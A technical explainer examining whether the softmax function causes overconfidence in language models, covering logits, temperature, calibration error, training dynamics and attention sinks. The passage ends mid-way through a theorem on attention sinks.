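# Softmax saturation as a possible cause of overconfidence in language models

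## How a language model turns scores into probabilities

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. These models are often overconfident, meaning they assign an answer more probability than their accuracy on similar questions justifies. They sometimes put nearly all the probability on one answer when none of the available answers is good, and a trivial hint sometimes changes their probabilities substantially. This matters because people and other programs use a model's confidence to decide when to check its work.

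One proposed cause of overconfidence is the softmax, a function that turns a list of raw scores into positive shares that add up to one. Almost every current language model applies it at the end, to get the probabilities of the next token, and many times inside the network, to weight the earlier text. The main rival explanation is that training makes models overconfident and the softmax only carries that overconfidence into the probabilities. Judging between the two requires no math harder than exponentials and averages.

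### From hidden vector to next token

When a language model processes the prompt "The capital of Australia is", it produces a list of numbers, the hidden vector, that encodes the context. The model also stores one vector of the same length for every token in its vocabulary. The output layer, the last stage of the network, multiplies the hidden vector by each token's vector, entry by entry, and adds up the products to give that token a single score. This score is usually called a logit, as in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017).

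A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so it is not yet a probability. The softmax makes it one by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits of 3, 2 and 1. Azimzadeh's *Softmax sensitivity to temperature* works through this example and also shows the effect of dividing or multiplying all three logits by ten.

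| Token | Logit | Exponential | Probability | Logits divided by 10 | Logits multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 3 | 20.09 | 0.665 | 0.367 | 0.99995 |
| Sydney | 2 | 7.39 | 0.245 | 0.332 | 0.00005 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 2.72 | 0.090 | 0.301 | 0.000000002 |

The program then draws a token at random using these probabilities, so "Canberra" comes up about two times in three. It adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

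A fixed difference between two logits becomes a fixed ratio between two probabilities. If one token's logit is one point higher than another's, that token is 2.72 times as likely. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, the denominator makes each probability depend on the entire list of scores. If Canberra's logit rises from 3 to 5, Sydney's probability drops from 24% to about 5%, even though Sydney's logit stays the same.

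The last two columns of the table show the effect of temperature, a number $T$ that divides every logit before the softmax. A temperature of 10 makes the distribution almost even, and 0.1 gives the top candidate almost all of the probability. The order of the candidates does not change. Users can often set the temperature, but a model can also learn to sharpen the distribution in the same way by producing logits that are further apart. The score scale is how widely the logits are spread, and tripling it has the same effect as cutting the temperature to a third.

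### The same function inside the network

The softmax also runs inside the transformer, the network design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) and still used by most language models. A transformer contains many attention heads, each of which brings information from earlier tokens to the current one.

An attention head computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. The current token's query encodes what would be relevant to it. An earlier token's key encodes what kind of information that token holds, and its value is the information to be passed on. The head takes the dot product of the current query with every key (the same multiply-and-add as in the output layer), scales the results down, and applies a softmax to turn them into weights that sum to one. It then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results.

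Suppose the text is "Anna put the letter in the drawer and locked it", and a head at "it" produces scores of 3 for "drawer", 2 for "letter" and 1 for "Anna". If we ignore the other words, the weights are the ones in the table, so the head's output is about two-thirds the value of "drawer", a quarter that of "letter" and a little of "Anna". The head blends these values rather than picking one word, so an attention weight of 0.67 is a mixing proportion, not a prediction about which word is right. Overconfidence in the attention weights is therefore different from overconfidence in the answer, and anyone who claims that the first leads to the second has to show how.

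Vaswani and colleagues scaled down the scores because they suspected that large ones would saturate the softmax, meaning that it would hardly respond to small changes in the scores. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of two 64-entry vectors has variance 64, and so a typical size of about 8. Dividing by the square root of the number of entries brings the typical size back to about 1 for such random vectors, but a trained attention head can still learn to produce queries and keys with larger entries.

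### Confidence, calibration and how to measure them

In this report, confidence means the highest probability that a model gives to any candidate, unless a study defines it otherwise. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give an example in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, where 80 out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Calibration is different from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong.

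The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It is computed by sorting answers into bins by confidence, taking the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging these gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the answers. For example, suppose 100 answers fall into two bins. The first has 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.95, and 48 of them (80%) are right, so the gap is 0.15. The second has 40 answers with an average confidence of 0.60, and 26 of them (65%) are right, so the gap is 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The second bin is underconfident, but its gap still adds to the ECE, so a high ECE does not by itself prove overconfidence.

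The image and document classifiers that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues tested mostly had ECEs between 0.04 and 0.10. In *Phases of Uncertainty*, Durai (2025) tracked the next-token predictions of small GPT-2 models during training and found ECEs of about 0.005 on text like the training data and up to 0.04 on news stories from a different collection.

These figures are less reliable than they look, because the ECE depends on where the bins fall and, for language models, on which tokens count as candidates. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can take the probability of "B" among all the tokens in the vocabulary, or keep only the answer letters and rescale their probabilities to sum to one. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) audited small open models in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* and found that this choice alone changed the ECE by 0.149 on average, more than the whole error in the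 worked example above.

### What the model computes and what it writes

This section is about token probability, which the softmax computes. A model can also state its confidence in words ("I am 90% sure"), but that is a separate quantity. The model generates the digits in "90%" token by token from softmax probabilities, like any other text, and its choice of digits depends on what it has learned to write in that context.

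The probability a model assigns to a token can differ greatly from the probability of the event the token describes. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to flip a fair coin and reply only with the result. The model gave "heads" a probability of 0.999, although in a separate chat it gave the correct odds for scenarios of this kind. This isn't necessarily overconfidence, because "heads" is a valid reply and the 0.999 measures how likely the model was to write it, not how likely a real coin is to land that way. Token probability can stand in for belief only when the question has a right answer.

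Karmakar and Chatterjee found that on MMLU-Pro, a hard ten-option exam, the stated confidence of five small models averaged 25 to 60 percentage points above their token-probability confidence on the same questions, and 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. On easier tests, the two measures had similar errors, and neither was consistently worse. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability on exam questions in African languages, but practically no difference between the two in English.

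Researchers disagree about whether token probability or stated confidence is the better signal. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the verdict can change with the method of comparison even when the answers stay the same. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) may explain the disagreement. It found that a model's internal signal of whether it is right and its stated confidence lie in almost perpendicular directions of the hidden vector. Token probability is the more direct test of the softmax hypothesis. If a model states more confidence than its token probabilities support, the softmax at the answer token cannot have caused the difference.

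The type of model a study used also matters. A base model has learned only to predict text, while a post-trained model, such as a chat assistant, has had further training on instructions, human preferences or rewards. Both normally end in the same softmax, yet Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training makes their calibration worse. Training is therefore a serious rival explanation for overconfidence.

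### Two behaviours to explain

The first behaviour is high confidence when all the candidates are poor. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested decision models, which take a query and a list of choices and return probabilities that sum to one. When no choice was correct, two of these models, Jev and Liquid d1, still answered every time, with a mean confidence between 0.49 and 0.87 depending on the model and the task. An even split over ten choices would give each 0.10. Munot could see only the probabilities these commercial systems return, so the result doesn't show what causes the behaviour.

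The other is overreaction to slight evidence. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave small models four-option exam questions and added a line such as "My dog thinks the answer is (C)". They measured the change in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that an answer is right to the probability that it is wrong. In two of the models, the added line raised the log-odds of the answer it named by 2 or more on average, enough to take an answer from 50% to about 88%. By Bayes' rule, advice from a source that does no better than chance should not change the log-odds. A shift of 2 would be appropriate for an adviser who is right about 71% of the time.

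These models wrote out a chain of reasoning before they answered, and the researchers estimated the probabilities by counting final answers over hundreds of runs. The shift therefore reflects many softmax steps in a row, as well as how the models interpreted the dog in their reasoning.

### Three claims about the softmax

"The softmax causes overconfidence" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence at all for another.

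Claim 1 is that **normalisation**, dividing by the total, hides how poor all the candidates are. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) treats the exponential of each logit as an amount of evidence for that candidate. In these terms, the softmax keeps each candidate's share of the evidence but discards the total, so logits of −7, −8 and −9 give exactly the same probabilities as 3, 2 and 1. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) makes the related argument that normalising over the whole vocabulary can distort a confidence signal present in the raw logits. The claim gains support if raw logits can distinguish questions with a good answer from questions without one where the probabilities cannot. It gains more if replacing the normalisation, with everything else held fixed, reduces the false certainty. It loses support if the raw total carries no such information,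 which is quite possible because ordinary training scores a model only on its probabilities. Normalisation also cannot produce false certainty alone, since three equally bad candidates with equal logits get a third each. Something else has to put one bad candidate well ahead of the others.

Claim 2, about score scale, offers a possible cause, which is that the logits spread too widely and so turn weak differences into near-certainty. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They found that its confidence matched its accuracy best at a temperature of 3.3. A logit gap of 3.3 gives 73% confidence at that temperature, compared with 96% at the standard temperature of 1. This kind of evidence supports the claim, and would be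 stronger if one temperature worked across many tasks. If each task needs its own temperature, a general excess of scale explains little. Rescaling also doesn't fully correct the dog example, because dividing the shift of 2 by 3.3 still leaves 0.6, when the right answer was zero. Finally, the softmax amplifies the spread of the logits, but training sets that spread, so even strong evidence for this claim would not separate the effect of the softmax from the effect of training.

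Claim 3 is about **rank**. The hidden vector has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens (hundreds against roughly a hundred thousand when Yang and colleagues wrote), which limits the combinations of probabilities the output layer can produce. In the extreme case, the hidden vector is a single number. If three tokens have the fixed values 1, 2 and 3, a positive number makes the third token most probable, a negative one makes the first most probable, and no number makes the second most probable. Yang and colleagues proved more generally that when the hidden vector is too short for the true table of log-probabilities, the model must get the distribution wrong in at least one context. Their theorem doesn't establish whether the error is too much confidence or too little. Supporting the claim would require experiments in which a less restricted output layer reduces overconfidence in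 an otherwise unchanged model. If removing the restriction leaves calibration the same, or if the errors are underconfident as often as overconfident, then the rank limit exists but doesn't explain overconfidence.

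## What the softmax does to weak differences

Claims 1 and 2 start from two easily checked facts about the softmax. Its output depends only on the gaps between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing. A small change in a gap has a large effect on the probabilities when the top logits are close together, and almost none when one is far above the rest.

### The level of the logits cancels out

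Suppose we add the same number $c$ to every logit. Each exponential grows by a factor of $e^c$, both in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so the factor cancels:

$$\frac{\exp(z_i + c)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j + c)} = \frac{e^c \exp(z_i)}{e^c \sum_j \exp(z_j)} = p_i$$

The softmax is shift invariant, meaning that adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, if four candidates have logits of 9, 5, 5 and 5, the first gets $e^4/(e^4+3)$, or about 95%. Subtracting 10 from each logit gives −1, −5, −5 and −5, and the first candidate still gets 95%. If a high logit means that a candidate fits well, the first list has a good candidate and the second has only bad ones, but nobody can tell from the 95% which list produced it.

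Subtracting the same number from every logit doesn't change the softmax's output, so standard libraries subtract the largest logit from all of them before exponentiating. This avoids exponentiating numbers above about 88, which gives results too large for the usual 32-bit format, as Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) explain in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*. For the same reason, *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) removes the average from a model's logits before comparing them from one step to the next.

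The level is easy to recover from the raw logits. One measure of it is the logarithm of the softmax's denominator, called the log-sum-exp, which is 9.05 for the first list above and −0.95 for the second. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives a real case from an image classifier. The classifier assigned two images confidences of 1.0 and 0.998, but their log-sum-exps were 32.49 and 14.08. It was right about the first image and wrong about the second, where it ranked the correct class 27th.

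Some of the difference in log-sum-exp between the two images may come from a difference in the top candidate's lead that rounding hides. The log-sum-exp also rises as that lead grows, and leads of 10 and 25 can both give a confidence that rounds to 1.0.

It is also unclear whether the overall level of the logits means much in a language model. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025) argues that a question the model met 3 times in training and one it met 3,000 times can end up with the same probabilities, despite the difference in evidence. That argument assumes that logits rise as evidence accumulates, but *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) describes their level as an extra degree of freedom, which can take any value without changing a classifier's predictions.

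Output logits can grow out of control during training, so some developers constrain their level. According to *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026), the most widely adopted remedy is z-loss, a penalty that pushes the log-sum-exp towards zero in every context. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) describes another, which subtracts the average token vector from every token's vector after each training step. This makes the mean logit zero for every hidden vector, so the mean cannot carry any evidence. Claim 1 is right that the softmax discards the level, but in models trained in these ways the level may contain little information.

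### Gaps become odds

A fixed gap between two logits gives fixed odds because the denominator cancels when we divide one probability by the other:

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = \exp(z_i - z_j)$$

A small gap between logits produces a small difference in probability. With only two candidates, a gap of 0.1 gives the top candidate a probability of 52%, a gap of 1 gives it 73%, and a gap of 4 gives it 98%. With more candidates, the same gap gives the top candidate a lower probability. In this table, the top candidate leads every other candidate by the same amount.

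| Lead over each rival | 2 candidates | 4 candidates | 100,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 27% | 0.001% |
| 1 | 73% | 48% | 0.003% |
| 4 | 98% | 95% | 0.05% |
| 15 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 97% |

For a token to reach 95% probability against 99,999 others that all share the same logit, its logit must be about 14.5 higher than theirs. In real vocabularies, though, most tokens have logits far below those of the few plausible ones. Barron and colleagues use a measure that covers both cases, the margin $m$, which is the top logit minus the log-sum-exp of all the others. The top token's probability is then $1/(1+e^{-m})$ for a vocabulary of any size. For logits of 9, 5, 5 and 5, the margin is 4 − log 3, or about 2.9.

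Gaps between logits can widen without further training. *Uncertainty Unveiled* (2025) found that adding more worked examples to the prompt raised the logit of the correct answer symbol relative to the alternatives, which pushed its probability towards 1. The extra confidence went to correct answers, so this isn't evidence of overconfidence, but it shows that the spread of the logits depends on the prompt as well as the weights.

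### A small change matters most near a tie

How much does a probability move when its logit moves a little? Differentiating the softmax formula gives

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_i} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} - \left(\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}\right)^2 = p_i(1-p_i)$$

The slope of $p_i$ with respect to its own logit is largest when $p_i$ is 0.5, where it equals 0.25. It falls to 0.0475 when $p_i$ is 0.95 and to about 0.001 when $p_i$ is 0.999. At 0.999 the softmax is saturated, and adding 0.1 to the leading logit raises its probability by about 0.0001.

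We can write each logit as a raw score $s_i$ multiplied by a scale $b$. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, write a logit as the product of the hidden vector's length, the candidate vector's length, and the cosine of the angle between them. If the candidates' vectors have similar lengths, the cosine acts as the raw score and the product of the lengths acts as the scale. The slope of $p_i$ with respect to $s_i$ is $b\,p_i(1-p_i)$, which is at most $b/4$.

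The next table shows the effect of raising the raw score of the first of two candidates by 0.2. That candidate starts slightly behind in the middle column and clearly ahead in the last column.

| Scale | Raw lead goes from −0.1 to 0.1 | Raw lead goes from 0.8 to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% to 52.5% | 69.0% to 73.1% |
| 10 | 26.9% to 73.1% | 99.97% to 99.995% |
| 40 | 1.8% to 98.2% | over 99.99% throughout |

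At a scale of 10, the same small change in raw score moves the probability by 46 points near a tie and by about 0.03 points when the candidate is already well ahead. A large scale can therefore produce unwarranted certainty when one candidate has a moderate raw lead, even if all the candidates are poor. It can also produce overreaction to slight evidence, but only when the raw scores are nearly equal.

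A saturated answer can still change. At a scale of 10, a change of 0.59 in the raw lead is enough to take a candidate from 5% to 95%, so a hint strong enough to erase the lead can also reverse it.

An increase of 2 in log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but a decrease of the same size lowers a probability of 99.9% only to 99.3%. A study that records only probabilities could therefore miss an overreaction in a model that was already nearly certain.

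### A limit on the sensitivity

The slope describes how one probability changes with one logit. The Lipschitz constant bounds the effect of changing all the logits at once. It is the largest ratio of the size of a change in the output to the size of the change in the input. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that the constant is 1/2 for the ordinary softmax and $b/2$ with a score scale of $b$. Many earlier papers had assumed 1, and at least one had reported 1/4.

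The bound is a half rather than a quarter because a change in one logit also affects the other candidates. Raising one logit by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises that candidate's probability by at most $\varepsilon/4$, and the other probabilities must fall by the same total, so the absolute changes add up to at most $\varepsilon/2$. Nair showed that the bound is the same if we measure size by the largest single change, Euclidean distance or any other $\ell_p$ norm.

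Whether we measure the sum of changes or the largest single change, the softmax is most sensitive, and reaches the bound, when one token holds exactly half of the probability. If the other 99,999 tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000 are tied, this happens when the leading token's logit is 11.5 higher than theirs. If all 100,000 tokens are tied, the softmax is very insensitive, because each token's slope is only about 0.00001.

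Nair also checked the bound by adding small random changes to the attention scores of GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B on 100 prompts from each of two test sets. The largest ratios on one set were 0.4999 and 0.4995. These are maxima over a very large number of score lists, so they show that some attention heads come close to the most sensitive state, but not how often this happens. In a simple control task with two actions and a scale of 4, the largest ratio was 1.9996, just under the predicted 2.

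At a scale of 1, then, the softmax shrinks changes in the logits. If one next-token probability jumps from 50% to 88%, the network has already increased the gap between that token's logit and the others by 2 before the softmax is applied. Claim 2 can therefore only be about how the network turns slight differences in the text into such large changes in its logits.

### Equal logits give equal probabilities

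The main objection to blaming the softmax for overconfidence is that it gives candidates with equal logits equal probabilities. This holds at any score scale, and Azimzadeh proves that exactly tied candidates still get equal probabilities as the temperature approaches zero. A network can therefore avoid false certainty by giving equally bad candidates the same logit.

Normalisation allows uncertainty at any scale, but a large scale leaves the network little room for error in scoring bad candidates. To keep the probability of the leading candidate of two below 60%, the gap between their logits must be less than 0.41. If the raw scores are multiplied by 10 to give the logits, those scores must agree to within 0.04.

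Image classifiers can use softmax confidence to separate familiar kinds of image from unfamiliar ones better than one might expect. Pearce and colleagues reviewed tests of this ability, which are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that a random familiar image gets higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing would score 50%. Softmax confidence alone scored between 75% and 99%, and methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs typically added only 1 to 5 points.

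They explain that a deep network filters for the features that distinguish its training classes. An unfamiliar image tends to lack those features or combine them in odd ways, so it produces a shorter hidden vector or one that points between the classes. A shorter hidden vector has the same effect as a higher temperature.

This is good evidence that a network can supply the uncertainty itself, although AUROC measures only the order of the confidences. A classifier that gave 99.9% to every familiar image and 99% to every unfamiliar one would have an AUROC of 100%. Pearce and colleagues also found that softmax confidence failed mainly because the network had given familiar and unfamiliar images overlapping hidden vectors. In those cases, the difference is lost before the softmax, so replacing the softmax would not restore it.

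Language models can also adjust the scale of their own logits. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies "entropy neurons" in the last layer of models with up to 7 billion parameters. These neurons add to the hidden vector in directions that the output layer maps to almost zero, which make up about a dozen of the 768 directions in GPT-2 Small. The addition makes the vector longer, so when the model normalises its length before the output layer, the part that affects the logits shrinks. All the logits move closer together, but the top token usually stays the same.

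To test this mechanism, the researchers fixed individual neurons at their average activity, first with the normalisation free to change and then with it held constant. Holding it constant removed much of the effect on the model's loss for six entropy neurons, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They also found that entropy neurons lowered the model's confidence when it was continuing a repeated passage, where a confident mistake would be heavily penalised. So a model learns to partly control the score scale from one token to the next, and anyone who claims the scale is too large has to explain why this control falls short.

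### Why training can keep widening the gaps

The loss function may be part of the explanation. Language models train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If there are two candidates and the correct one's logit is higher by 2, the loss is 0.127. If the model doubles all its logits, the difference becomes 4 and the loss falls to 0.018, although the model has learned nothing new about which answer is right.

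If the correct candidate is behind by 2, doubling the logits raises the loss from 2.13 to 4.02. With these gaps, doubling lowers the average loss only if the model is right more than 17 times for every time it is wrong. Mistakes therefore limit the scale of the logits, but a model that has memorised its training examples makes hardly any on them. The scale can then grow to a level that fits the model's accuracy on those examples but is too large for new questions.

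Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, found that the logits of a ten-class image classifier grew throughout training, for unfamiliar images as well as familiar ones. They then trained the same kind of network with the overall size of its logits held fixed. In one example, the ordinary network had a confidence of 1.0 on both a familiar and an unfamiliar image, while the new network had 0.66 on the familiar image and 0.14 on the unfamiliar one. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images mistaken for familiar fell from 50% to 16%, averaged over six collections. Both networks ended in a softmax, so the improvement came from controlling the scale of the logits during training.

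In the small networks studied in *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026), cross-entropy produced logits about 15 times as large as squared error did (an overall size of 11.5 against 0.78). Squared error penalizes logits that overshoot its fixed target. The larger scale changed how confident the networks were, but confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well under both losses, with AUROCs of 0.842 and 0.836.

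In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on arithmetic such as addition modulo 113 and examined the direction of the training updates. Once a network got every training example right, its updates increasingly pointed in the direction that only scales up the logits, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layer.

The margin can keep growing after the softmax saturates. The pull on the correct token's logit is $1-p$, which shrinks roughly as $e^{-m}$ as the margin $m$ grows. But Adam, a widely used training algorithm, divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so tiny gradients can still produce full-sized steps. Barron and colleagues calculated that if training also applies weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, the margin should settle near $\log(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a small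 constant in Adam's formula. With the default $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, this limit is 18.4, and a small transformer learning addition modulo 31 stopped at 17.9. At that margin, the model gives all the wrong answers together less than one chance in 50 million. Without weight decay, the margins kept rising.

Barron and colleagues note that such extreme margins are uncommon in large-scale training. Text also differs from arithmetic in that the same context can have several correct continuations. In *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models*, Thrampoulidis (2024) gives the example "She is excellent at her role as a", which "doctor", "lawyer" or "reviewer" might follow. He proves that if "doctor" follows three times as often as "lawyer", the gap between their logits settles at log 3, or about 1.1. Only the gaps between these tokens and the ones that never follow keep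 growing.

That result considerably limits the argument from cross-entropy, because training can give the right odds between plausible words. The result applies to a simplified model in which only the output layer learns and contexts repeat exactly. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) derives the same odds when the hidden vectors can also change, but assumes that they have at least as many entries as the vocabulary has tokens, which real models don't. Long passages also rarely occur twice word for word. If a model memorises the one continuation it saw, the other plausible words count as tokens that never follow, and the theorem doesn't rule out a growing gap between them and the memorised word.

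Language models show some evidence of the same pressure. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) separates the loss into parts, one of which depends on the correct token's score rather than its rank. This part's share of the loss grows with model size, and the paper concludes that current training overemphasizes it. The growing share is consistent with an excess of scale, but it does not measure calibration.

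### Restricting the softmax to a short list

Normalisation can also create high confidence after the model has finished its calculation. Programs that use a language model as a classifier often allow only a few labels as answers and rescale their probabilities to sum to one. *AdapTrack* (2025) gives the formula:

$$P_{\text{restricted}}(l) = \frac{P(l)}{\sum_{k \in \text{permitted}} P(k)}$$

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 2%, "no" 0.1%, and all other tokens together 97.9%. Restricting the choice to the two labels raises "yes" to 95%. This keeps the odds between them at 20 to 1, but someone who sees only the 95% can't tell that the model would almost certainly have written something else. The second normalisation discards the labels' combined probability of 2.1%, which was a sign that they fitted badly.

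Dividing each label's probability by the total for all permitted labels is correct if one of the labels must be right and the other tokens are irrelevant to which one it is. It goes wrong when the list of labels may lack a right answer, or when the excluded tokens favour one label over another.

In *The Silent Vote*, Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026) studied the second problem, which they call renormalization bias. A model might describe a text as "thrilling" when the program permits only "joy" and "sadness", so the probability of "thrilling" counts for neither. Their method credits the probability of each of the 50 most probable tokens to the labels whose vectors are similar to that token's. They tested it on two small models, using Reddit comments labelled by emotion and online comments rated for toxicity. For Qwen-3-1.7B, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.574 to 0.069 on the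 emotions and from 0.482 to 0.108 on toxicity. Human raters gave the comment "I would just mute this troll" an average toxicity rating of 0.70, compared with 0.94 from the restricted softmax and 0.72 from the new method.

These are large improvements, but they don't measure how much of the original error came from the discarded tokens. Recovering lost probability doesn't always reduce confidence, since adding the probability of "thrilling" to that of "joy" would make the model more confident in "joy". The new method also tends to flatten the distribution, because one token can count towards several similar labels, and Badhe and colleagues didn't compare it with simply raising the temperature. Flattening can't be the whole explanation, because changing the temperature would have left the chosen labels the same, and the new method chose better ones. Its F1 score, which combines missed labels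 and false alarms, rose from 0.229 to 0.267 on the emotions.

When an answer is several tokens long, applying the restriction at each step causes a further distortion. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes three binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, under a rule that exactly one digit must be 1. The model gives the three permitted strings, 001, 010 and 100, equal probability, so under the rule each should have a probability of one third. But both 0 and 1 are permitted as the first digit, so each keeps its probability of one half. A first digit of 1 can only lead to 100, so that string gets a probability of one half, while 001 and 010 get a quarter each.

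## Attention when no earlier token is relevant

An attention head's weights always sum to one, even when none of the tokens so far is relevant. Under Claim 1, this should cause problems, because the normalised weights don't show that every token matches badly. Trained models mostly avoid this by giving nearly all of the weight to a token that contributes almost nothing to the head's output.

### What a head passes on when nothing matches

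Suppose a head has learned to fetch information from the last opening bracket, but the text contains no brackets. If its scores for three words are −7, −8 and −9, the head gives them the same weights as it would for scores of 3, 2 and 1, because softmax is shift-invariant. The head then adds two-thirds of the first word's value vector to its output, as it would if that word were a good match.

If all the scores are equal, the head passes on the plain average of the value vectors. The average of 100 vectors of length 1 that point in random directions has a length of about 0.1, so most of the irrelevant content cancels. But anything the vectors have in common remains. If each contains the same component of length 0.5, so does the average. The head therefore adds some noise and a constant to the current token's hidden vector, and a large model has thousands of heads.

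Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, called this a bug in the attention formula. He argued that softmax is suitable for choosing among alternatives but not for making optional additions, and that the bug affects specialised heads most because they more often have nothing to add. *Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem attention underload and contrasts it with attention overload, in which a head gives many tokens considerable weight and blurs their content together.

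### A token that absorbs the weight

Trained models usually put the unwanted weight on an attention sink, a token that receives most of a head's attention although it carries little content. The sink is usually the first token, which every later token can attend to. In many models, the first token is a special marker placed at the start of every text.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, counted the attention heads that gave the first token at least 80% of their weight on average. In Meta's Llama 3.1 models, such heads made up 46% of the 1,024 heads in the smallest version (8 billion parameters) and 78% of the 16,128 heads in the largest (405 billion).

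A head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B puts nearly all of its weight on the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the opening marker. Of the value vectors measured in this head, the marker's was the shortest and the apostrophe's the longest, so the head changes the current token's hidden vector a lot after an apostrophe and very little elsewhere.

According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the first token's keys are also unusually short, which would normally give it low attention scores. Its scores are still high because its keys point in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries.

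A sink does more than absorb spare weight. If its value vector is exactly zero, the head's output is

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{z_j} v_j}{e^{z_0} + \sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_0$ is the sink's score, and $z_j$ and $v_j$ are the scores and value vectors of the other tokens. Suppose there are 100 other tokens, all with a score of 0. A sink with a score of 9.2 takes 99% of the weight, and the head passes on only 1% of the average of the others. If one of the 100 tokens has a score of 4, it would get 36% of the weight without the sink but gets only 0.5% with it. A token with a score of 14 would get 99% even with the sink.

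The sink's score therefore works as a threshold. To have much effect, a token must outscore the sink as well as the other tokens, so the level of the scores matters, provided that the sink's own score stays roughly constant. Guo, Pai and colleagues found evidence that it does in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024). They added 128 different tokens, one at a time, to the end of a short text and measured the attention scores in one layer of the language model OLMo 7B. The scores of the sink tokens varied much less than those of the other tokens.

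The same researchers found a head in Llama 2 7B whose attention pattern depends on the kind of text. It attends to a variety of tokens in GitHub code but puts its weight on the first token in Wikipedia articles. When they set the head's values to zero, the model's loss rose considerably on code and hardly changed on Wikipedia. The head was therefore contributing almost nothing on Wikipedia articles, even though its attention weights still summed to one.

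Guo, Pai and colleagues propose that a head becomes dormant in this way when the model can predict the next token without it and adding the value of any ordinary earlier token would make the prediction worse. They trained a small transformer on sequences in which each next character followed fixed statistics, except after any of three trigger characters, when it was a copy of the character before the trigger. The head learned to copy after the triggers and attended to the first token everywhere else.

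In their account, two changes during training reinforce each other. A token with a small value vector does little harm when a head attends to it, so training raises its attention score. The extra attention then pushes its value vector closer to zero. Saved versions of OLMo from different stages of training fit this account. In one layer, the sink tokens' share of the attention rose quickly to 90–100%, and their value vectors later shrank well below those of other tokens.

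A head that puts 99% of its attention weight on a sink adds almost nothing, because the sink's value vector is small. Very uneven attention weights are therefore not evidence of overconfidence unless the favoured token also has a substantial value vector.

### Ran-Milo's theorem

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that softmax attention needs a sink for at least one simple task. Each sequence has a fixed first token, one trigger token at a random later position, and ordinary tokens everywhere else. Three entries of each token's vector record which kind of token it is. The remaining entries hold random content, except in the first token, which has none.

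The model must output the average of the tokens from the second through the trigger when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position. This resembles the apostrophe head, which outputs almost nothing except after an apostrophe. The error is the largest distance between the output and its target across all positions and possible sequences.

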